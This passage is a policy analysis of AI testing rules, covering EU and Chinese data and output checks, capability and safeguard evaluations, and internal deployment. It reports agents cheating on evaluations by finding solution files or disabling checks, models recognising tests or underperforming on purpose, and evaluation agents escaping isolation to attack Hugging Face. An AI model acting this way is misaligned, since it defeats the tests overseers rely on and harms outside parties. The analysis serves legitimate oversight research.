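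General-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to compare their data with an intended purpose. The Act instead requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The developer names the large public data sets it used, states whether it used licensed, user or synthetic data, and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in broad ranges. It also lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content taken, although smaller companies may list fewer.

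A large newspaper can use such a list to learn that a developer scraped its site, but a photographer whose small site supplied 40 pictures will probably not find that site listed. Under the Act's recitals, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, should check that developers have met this duty without assessing their data work by work, so an omission could easily go unnoticed. The summary is more useful to copyright owners than to people concerned about the model's behaviour, because it does not estimate how much of the content was unlawful or biased.

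### China's 31 risks and its samples of training data

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released a supporting technical document, TC260-003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) provides an English text. Some of the companies that must meet the national standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. The authorities do not appear to have revised it in 2026.

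Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven violate other people's rights, such as through defamation or breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

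Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain or an open data set, a company must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it shows any of the first 29 risks, the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and drops any source that fails. The standard sets no sample size for these checks. The company then filters all the data and tests what remains. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and 98% must pass. The pass mark for software is probably higher because keyword searches miss some violations.

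| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, no size set | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
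| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The 2024 document has the same pass marks but slightly different sampling. It sets a sample of 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, instead of 4,000 of each type, and has separate keyword and classifier tests of the model's answers, with 1,000 questions each.

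The standard also has tests of where data came from. For data that a company collected itself, an assessor draws at least 1,000 items and looks for collection records. The assessor then draws another 100 and checks whether the owners had forbidden collection, for example through the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. All of them must pass. If 1% of a collection had been gathered against the owners' wishes, it would pass the 100-item check about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

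A companion standard covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in more depth. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy, according to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*.

### Questions the chatbot must refuse and questions it must answer

The drafters also wrote tests of what the model produces, evidently because they did not expect clean data to guarantee good behaviour. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each kind of political or discriminatory content and at least 20 for each of the others. It updates the bank every month. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the answers must show none of the risks.

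Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, test refusals, using a sample of 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sample from the first bank, which contains questions it should refuse. It may refuse at most 5% of the sample from the second, which contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

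The cap on refusals of permitted questions prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Such a chatbot would score 100% on the bank of forbidden questions but be useless to a student writing a history essay. To pass on both banks, the company has to teach the model to tell forbidden questions about a subject from permitted ones.

### What a pass proves

A company that samples 300 forbidden questions passes if the model wrongly answers no more than 15. Suppose a model refuses only 93% of such questions. It would answer 21 of 300 on average, but some samples will be kinder than others. If the questions come from a very large bank, the chance of 15 or fewer wrong answers is:

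P(pass) = Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>15</sup> C(300, k) × 0.07<sup>k</sup> × 0.93<sup>300−k</sup> ≈ 0.103

The substandard model passes about one time in ten. If the company can draw five fresh samples and report the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.103)<sup>5</sup>, or about 42%. Neither document limits the number of attempts. Conversely, a model that refuses exactly 95% of the questions would fail about 43% of the time by chance.

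A small bank reduces the role of luck. If the bank has the minimum 500 questions and the model wrongly answers 35 of them, a sample of 300 covers most of the bank. The chance of a pass then falls to about one in forty, and the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 12%. A larger sample from a large bank would also reduce the role of luck. With a sample of 3,000 questions and the same 95% mark, the model that refuses 93% would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts, while one that refuses 96% would pass more than 99% of the time.

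Companies write their own test questions, which is a more serious problem that a bigger sample would not solve. Two companies can both report 95% even if one asked much easier questions, so a regulator cannot rank their models by these scores. The national standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A company could therefore train its model to refuse the same questions it will be tested on, an example of Goodhart's law.

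The pass marks also apply to the whole sample, not to each risk. If one risk has 20 questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused nearly everything else would still pass, while giving users no protection against that risk.

### From the test to the filing

A company must assess its service and file with the authorities if the service has "public opinion" attributes or the capacity for "social mobilisation", a category broad enough to include most public chatbots. Under the 2024 document, the company submits its assessment report when it files. It may do the assessment itself, but the report must then be signed by its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment. Signing gives these people a reason to be careful, but it does not let officials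 see the samples that failed.

Missing a pass mark does not automatically stop a filing under that document. The company can explain that it used another method with the same effect, or describe how it plans to meet the requirement later, and its report then concludes that the requirements are "partially met". Mondaq's *《生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求》（征求意见稿）要点解读*, a legal commentary on the 2023 draft, warns that officials may ask the company to change its report.

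The national standard is stricter than the 2024 document in some places and looser in others. Its main text keeps the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers. The other pass marks in the table, which the 2024 document presents as requirements, are now in an appendix of assessment methods labelled "for reference". The standard is also only recommended, as the letters GB/T indicate, although a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it because it was written to support filing. CSET questions how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

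By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of new filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Another 955 applications that call a filed model had registered separately with local offices. Applications must display the name and filing or registration number of the model they use. Members of the public can use this to check that the model has been filed, but they cannot see its scores.

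In 2026 China's police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, inspected models and services that had already filed or registered. It found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of companies, according to *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. One leading developer left the training and qualifications of its data labellers entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about them, although the standard makes companies responsible for both. The report does not give the number of companies inspected or the seriousness of the faults, so the 60% is hard to interpret. But the ministry itself concluded that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

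etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration published draft opinions in November 2026. Under them, a developer that followed the law and took reasonable precautions could cite this to reduce or avoid liability for harmful output, which may soon give companies another reason to keep good records. If courts accepted a passed assessment as evidence of reasonable precautions, the weaknesses of the sampling would matter more.

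### Content and capability

The pass marks measure how a model responds to forbidden questions, whereas capability evaluations are meant to measure what it is able to do. A model that refuses 95% of questions about making a nerve agent may still be able to give correct instructions, and a user may get them by rewording the question or by downloading the model and retraining it. A much weaker model could fail the same test by giving instructions that do not work.

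The tests would probably count a working recipe for a weapon as content prohibited by law or as a danger to other people's health, both of which are on the list of risks. But it would count as one bad answer among 1,000, the same as an insulting remark about someone's occupation. The 90% mark allows 100 bad answers, however serious they are. A system that takes actions may also do harm without writing any forbidden text, for example by breaking into a computer.

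The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. In its introduction to an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET observed that the standard mainly aimed to prevent output the Communist Party finds objectionable, in which CSET included pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's rule.

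Enforcement has had a similar emphasis. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI regulation in 2025, finds that local penalties mostly concerned content and missing filings. In June, for example, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. The police inspectors found that most companies still concentrated their protective resources on making the model say fewer wrong things and had no verifiable control over how its output and data were used. The pass marks may not have caused this focus, since Chinese companies already had strong reasons to fear a politically embarrassing answer. But a company that spent its whole safety budget on refusals could meet every numerical mark for its chatbot's answers.

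## Testing before release

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do as well as what it will say, mostly take place shortly before release. By then training is over, and testers have a particular model that they can copy, run thousands of times or hand to a government laboratory. The planned release date sets a deadline for testing, so an agency can ask for access 30 days ahead. Release is also a decision for which an identifiable company can be held accountable.

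The last chance to act on an open-weight model is before its release, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can still add a filter or withdraw the model later.

A test before release covers one version of a model and one way of using it. Developers update their models continually, and they sometimes use unreleased models to write their own software. Governments also approve new cars before sale, but a car maker doesn't normally change the engine a few weeks later.

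### The steps of a capability evaluation

To work out which abilities to look for, a tester begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. For example, someone with no laboratory training might try to use an AI model to grow a dangerous virus. That person would have to learn the procedure, obtain the materials, do delicate work by hand and diagnose failures. The AI model could explain the procedure and suggest why a cell culture died, but it could not supply the materials.

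*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance by government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU. It advises testers to precisely define the ability they want to measure before testing, and to state which parts they are leaving out. A threat model can also be too narrow. Kasirzadeh (2024) pointed out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that an attacker might combine several models that had each passed their own test.

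The tester then chooses tasks that represent the obstacles. Written questions with fixed answers are the cheapest, because software can grade them. Open-ended questions need a rubric and a judge. In agentic tests, the model uses tools over many steps, for example to break into a practice computer network. Uplift studies, usually the most expensive option, compare what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with only their usual tools.

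The tasks must also be hard enough to tell models apart. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On 29 of them, the best models scored so alike that the results could hardly distinguish them. The problem was almost as common among newer benchmarks, affecting 43% of those less than two years old.

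The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. A model may fail a task because the prompt was unclear, because it had too little time to reason, or because it refused. The tester rewrites the instructions, raises the reasoning effort, adds tools and tries again. This risks tuning the prompt to the test questions, so the International Network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total, and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score.

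Setting questions aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 300 questions leaves only 60 to 90 for the final score, and if a model answers half of them correctly, its score has a margin of error of 10 to 13 percentage points. The International Network calls its percentages for this split a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark doesn't need most of its questions for tuning.

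The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

Which success rate matters depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked and can easily try ten times, so the 65% rate over ten attempts is the better estimate of the danger. Someone following laboratory advice may need a week to find out that it was wrong, so the 10% rate for a single attempt is closer to the help that person would get.

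Software can score a multiple-choice answer or confirm that a program runs, but testers often use another AI model to grade longer answers. The International Network recommends comparing a sample of those grades with human ones, keeping complete logs and reading the transcripts, especially of failures. A transcript may show that the model misread the question or declined to answer, in which case a score of zero isn't evidence that it lacks the ability.

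Finally, the company compares the score with a threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict it to selected customers or hold it back. Most thresholds come from developers' own safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond to dangerous abilities. A threshold is easier to defend if it refers to something outside the test, such as the score of a trained biologist. Kasirzadeh criticised the first version of Anthropic's framework for not rigorously justifying even its definition of a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

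That framework called for tests each time training compute had grown fourfold. Developers can therefore test long before release, but outsiders rarely see a partly trained model, and its abilities may change greatly in post-training.

### Testing the model's safeguards

A safeguard test checks whether people can get harmful help from the product as the company will sell it, with its refusals and filters switched on. A capability evaluation measures what the model could do without those safeguards. If testers leave the filters on during a capability evaluation and count refusals as wrong answers, a very capable model can look harmless.

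Developers therefore frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. In the autumn the government renamed it CAISSI, adding "Super Intelligence" to its full name.

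Safeguard results are harder to generalise. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get past a filter and fail every time. The true success rate could still be about 0.3%, or 300 of every 100,000 malicious requests. Real attackers also learn from each other's failures and may be more inventive than the testers. Kasirzadeh stresses this limit of red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

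Refusal rates also say little without knowing how often people ask. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm made up about 0.05% of requests and sexual content about 5.9%. Multiplying each topic's share of requests by the proportion the model did not refuse gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in every 91,000 requests and one unrefused sexual request in every 110. The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. This calculation ignores severity, so a regulator worried about weapons would still need to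 give one successful request for a nerve agent far more weight than a thousand sexually explicit stories.

Some tests measure both what a model knows and whether it refuses dangerous requests. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, is a set of 600 written chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially harmful. A regulator would want both results, because better filters could stop a model from answering such questions but would not remove its knowledge.

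### What testers have agreed on by late 2026

Several public bodies have written guidance on how to run tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which covers tests that software can grade. The International Network used that draft as the basis for its own guidance for independent testers. The UK's AI Security Institute announced in July that the Network's guidance was complete (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). That guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests, uplift studies or how to build new tests, and it refers testers elsewhere for most problems specific to agents.

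NIST has begun to fill one of those gaps. In November it published a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, and it invited comments until 22 February in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) NIST is also testing models on data they have never seen. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that this program will start with models that handle both images and text.

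The international standards bodies ISO and IEC move more slowly and write in more general terms. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 explains how to apply established software testing standards to AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure how accurately a machine-learning system sorts things into categories. Both help a company test a tumour detector methodically, but neither sets the level of hacking ability at which a model counts as dangerous.

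| Document or arrangement | What it covers | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automatically graded tests | Voluntary; draft published for comment |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Draft open for comment until February 2027 |
| International Network guidance | Automatically graded tests by independent testers | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Software-testing methods applied to AI | Voluntary |
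| CAISI agreements | Government tests before and after release | Voluntary for developers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber abilities | Voluntary for developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation of models with systemic risk | Binding, but with no prescribed test |

Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, so five major developers now give CAISI early access under the American agreements. The centre has no permanent basis in law, and a future administration could close it.

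In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires officials to build a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

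This trigger is based on capability, which compute thresholds only approximate, but it has little effect because developers can decline to take part. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Cravath lawyers explain that an earlier version allowed 90 days, which the White House shortened in response to industry concerns. They also expect developers to have limited knowledge of the threshold.

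Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but independent researchers then cannot check whether the benchmark measures anything useful. Wang (2026) reported in August, in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, that the government had disclosed neither the testing metrics nor a starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish the threat model, the kinds of task and the margin of error.

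The government can compel developers by other means. Soon after the order, officials became concerned that people could bypass the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, and used export controls to make the company suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, except for some on one of the models that applied to organisations outside the United States. Anthropic could not have learned in advance from any published testing method how strong its safeguards had to be.

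The White House Accord of September added promises of third-party evaluations, which *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes as voluntary. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests. The Act does not name the protocols. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds that evaluations should be reproducible, and that their results should reflect the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test and should hold outside the test. A developer can satisfy both the Act and the code with tasks it chooses itself.

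Even if testers followed the published methods perfectly, a regulator would find their scores hard to compare. A tester can compare models fairly by giving them identical prompts, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look incapable. The International Network therefore wants graders to use the same criteria for every model, but lets the prompts differ when the aim is to find the most a model can do. A regulator could instead standardise the effort spent testing each model, for example by allowing the same number of expert hours and the same computing budget. None of the guidance sets such a budget.

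### When the score depends on the scorer

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do unaided, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

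Cheating here means reaching the required result without doing the task. The International Network gives examples such as a model that finds the solution file in the testing environment, or disables the check that its program keeps failing. A tester can count such an attempt as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work, or leave it out, because the model may have been able to do the work honestly. A tester can also count it as a success, because ingenuity in getting round a check is an ability that a security agency would want to know about.

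The results spread so widely because a horizon often involves extrapolation. METR fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths, which one can write as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 0.6 and the model honestly completes 45% of 16-hour tasks, cheats on 30% and fails the rest. The same transcripts then give three different horizons, depending on how cheating is scored. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is about 11 hours. If the cheated attempts are excluded, the success rate is 64% and the horizon is 43 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75% and the horizon is 100 hours.

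METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is in the range it trusts. Whether a law for models with a horizon above 40 hours covered this one would depend on a measurement choice that the law would probably not mention. Standards can specify that choice, but people would still have to write, try out and time the longer tasks that are missing.

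### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to follow one model through a training run and found that signs of the model recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Testers generally find these signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true figure could be higher.

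How much test recognition distorts a result depends on the total share of tests the model recognises. For example, a model might misbehave 5% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in about 4% of them, a tolerable error. If it recognises 90%, they will observe misbehaviour in 0.5% and may conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is.

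Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested is the biggest problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it lies to its user. It matters less for tests of ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. A model could still do badly on purpose, though, and its low score would be falsely reassuring. The International Network asks testers to report any recognition they observe, but measuring recognition that a model doesn't express remains an open research problem. More realistic tests help until models learn to recognise those too.

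### Hundreds of benchmarks, few error bars

In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks to examine the benchmarks' construct validity. Ulurmak and Kurban note that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Without these, a difference due to chance can be mistaken for progress. If one model scores 60% and another 64% on the same 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is between nine and ten points, assuming the two sets of results are independent, so the second model may be no better.

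Statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores are well understood. NIST has tested one on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The method estimates how hard each question is and separates a model's score on the benchmark's own questions from its likely accuracy on other questions of the same kind. This shows how uncertain a score is, but not whether the questions were the right ones.

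Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks, using prepared triggers such as a fixed list of attacks. Only two looked for dangers that nobody had anticipated. About 79% relied mainly or wholly on a pass-or-fail rate, and 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm. Only 14 gave a principled reason for their scale. They warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that toxic text does.

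These reviews mostly covered research benchmarks, and a developer's private tests for biological weapons risks may be more careful. But independent testers often start from public benchmarks because they are free and come with software.

### A laboratory trial against a written test

In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, scored 44%. Judged by these scores alone, a chatbot seemed able to give a beginner better advice than most laboratories could.

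Hong and colleagues ran a more direct test that summer and published it in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. The main endpoint was completing the whole sequence, which four of 77 people (5.2%) did in the AI group and five of 76 (6.6%) did in the internet-only group.

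This endpoint is still a proxy, since nobody made a weapon, but it is much closer to the harm than a written answer. It includes pipetting, contamination and the difficulty a beginner has in knowing what to ask. In a written test, somebody has already identified the problem, described it clearly and sometimes attached a photograph.

The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues would have needed about 640 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

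The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests some benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive in a dish), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

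The choice of participants and models also limits what the trial can show. Beginners may lack the manual skills to use good advice, while someone with a year of laboratory work might gain more from it. A determined group could also work for longer than the trial allowed. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial has yet reported results for the much stronger models of 2026. People have also had another year to learn how to use chatbots.

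Trials like this one don't fit easily into a release schedule. Hong and colleagues' experiment took a summer, while the American order gives the government at most 30 days. A developer that wanted such evidence for each new model would have to start the trial before finishing the model, or run it on the previous version and argue that the new one is similar enough.

### When an imperfect test rules out a risk

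Defenders of capability evaluations reply that a test can be useful without predicting harm accurately, because it can show that a model is too weak to help with a particular crime. If a model cannot answer basic questions about virus cultures, it will not guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a trial is unnecessary.

Failing a test is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the test measures something an attacker would need from the model. Failure at easy hacking exercises is good evidence that a model can't attack a bank, because the attack includes the same steps and harder ones. Failure at university chemistry questions is weaker evidence that a model can't help make a poison, since it might have learned one recipe without learning the subject.

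Testers must also try as hard as an attacker would, by switching off the safeguards, giving the model suitable tools and allowing repeated attempts. Even then, a model that scores just under the threshold may exceed it a few months later, when someone writes better software around it or trains it further. A wider gap between the score and the threshold gives more protection, and the model needs a new test when that gap closes. Testers also need some reason to think the model did its best, which is harder to establish for models that recognise tests.

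A high score on a written test supports a much weaker conclusion than a low one. The virology questions and the laboratory trial suggest that a model can know a great deal without making novices much more successful. Cheap written tests therefore work best as a screen. The developer can stop there if a model does badly, but if it does well, the developer needs an uplift study, strong safeguards or some other evidence, possibly combined into a structured argument called a safety case.

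The best models now do well on many of the inexpensive screening tests for dangerous capabilities, so these tests can rule out a threat for fewer and fewer of the models that regulators care about most. Ruling out one threat also doesn't rule out others. A model that can't help with viruses may be excellent at fraud, and two models that each fail at a harmful task may succeed at it together.

Kasirzadeh attributes false clearances to gaps of this kind, since a developer may consider too few threats or evaluate each of its models in isolation. She suggests tying companies' financial obligations to the accuracy of their risk classifications. That would give developers a reason to look harder for dangerous abilities, provided someone could later establish that the model had them when it was tested. An investigator would need the exact model version, the settings and the full logs to do this,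 and the International Network already advises testers to record them.

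## Use inside the company before release

By the time a developer tests a model for release, its own staff may have used the model for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). A legal duty that begins at release does not apply during those months, or to a model the developer never releases.

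A model can do damage before it is released. During reinforcement learning it may run programs and use tools, and its behaviour changes from week to week. Testers switch off its safeguards to find out what it can do. Staff may connect it to the company's code, its security systems or the software that trains the next model. Lorica (2026) reports in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that an internal OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September 2026, and that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

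A model can also escape its developer's control by theft or accident. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, written before the incidents of 2026, describes a developer whose own tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. A rule on release would keep that model off the market, but someone could still steal it or leak it from the company's servers.

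### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are systems that use tools to work through long tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate these agents from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the evaluation would score them.

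The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release model, according to *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The attack did not involve a public release. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented it, because it happened while OpenAI was running such a test.

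Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and Google and Meta have made similar disclosures. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) concludes that policymakers should oversee the writing of scientifically based protocols for AI research itself. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards to cover risky uses of advanced models that happen out of public view.

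### When an unsold model counts as on the European market

The EU's AI Act does not mention internal use by name, so whether it applies before release depends on two phrases. A company "places on the market" a model or system when it first makes it available for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. It "puts into service" a system when it supplies it to a customer for first use, or for its own use in the Union. The Act covers AI systems in both cases, but general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The duties on systemic risk apply to models, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a model used only by its staff, even if the system built on it is regulated.

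Pistillo, of Apollo Research, doubts that this argument would succeed. His main reason is Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model can do little research without software that lets it read files and run experiments. When a developer adds that software and gives the result to staff in the EU, it has put a system into service and, under the recital, placed the model on the market.

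He also argues that a "commercial activity" need not involve a sale, since the EU's general guide to product rules defines it as supplying goods in a business-related context. He concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two phrases. But under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover a weak, specialised model in an internal tool and leave out the company's most capable one.

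Opponents can cite the same recital, which also exempts a developer's own model from these duties when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The law firm Weil, in *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, interprets placing a model on the market as making it available to others, though not necessarily selling it. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, concludes that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act, so an incident in a controlled test may not be covered.

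The Commission's 2025 guidelines fall between these two positions. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, they count internal use as placing a model on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that screens job applicants in Dublin would qualify because it affects the applicants' rights. It is less clear whether a model that helps to design next year's model would qualify. The developer can argue that the future product does not exist yet, while an official can reply that the company could not build it on schedule without the current one.

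The Act also exempts, in Article 2(6), AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, but the Act defines neither kind. Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, which regulates laboratory research on less than a tonne of a substance a year more lightly than work to scale up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively so they can study deception, but not a model that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently. Pistillo admits that the distinction is blurry, because a scientific discovery about how models learn may become the basis of the next product.

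| What the developer is doing | If the Act covers internal use broadly | If it covers internal use narrowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a model that nobody uses yet | Probably outside | Outside |
| Testing a model before anyone uses it | Probably outside | Outside |
| Using a model to run a service it sells in the EU | Covered | Covered if essential to the service |
| Using a model to help build its successor | Covered | Probably outside |
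| Studying a small model built only for science | Outside | Outside |

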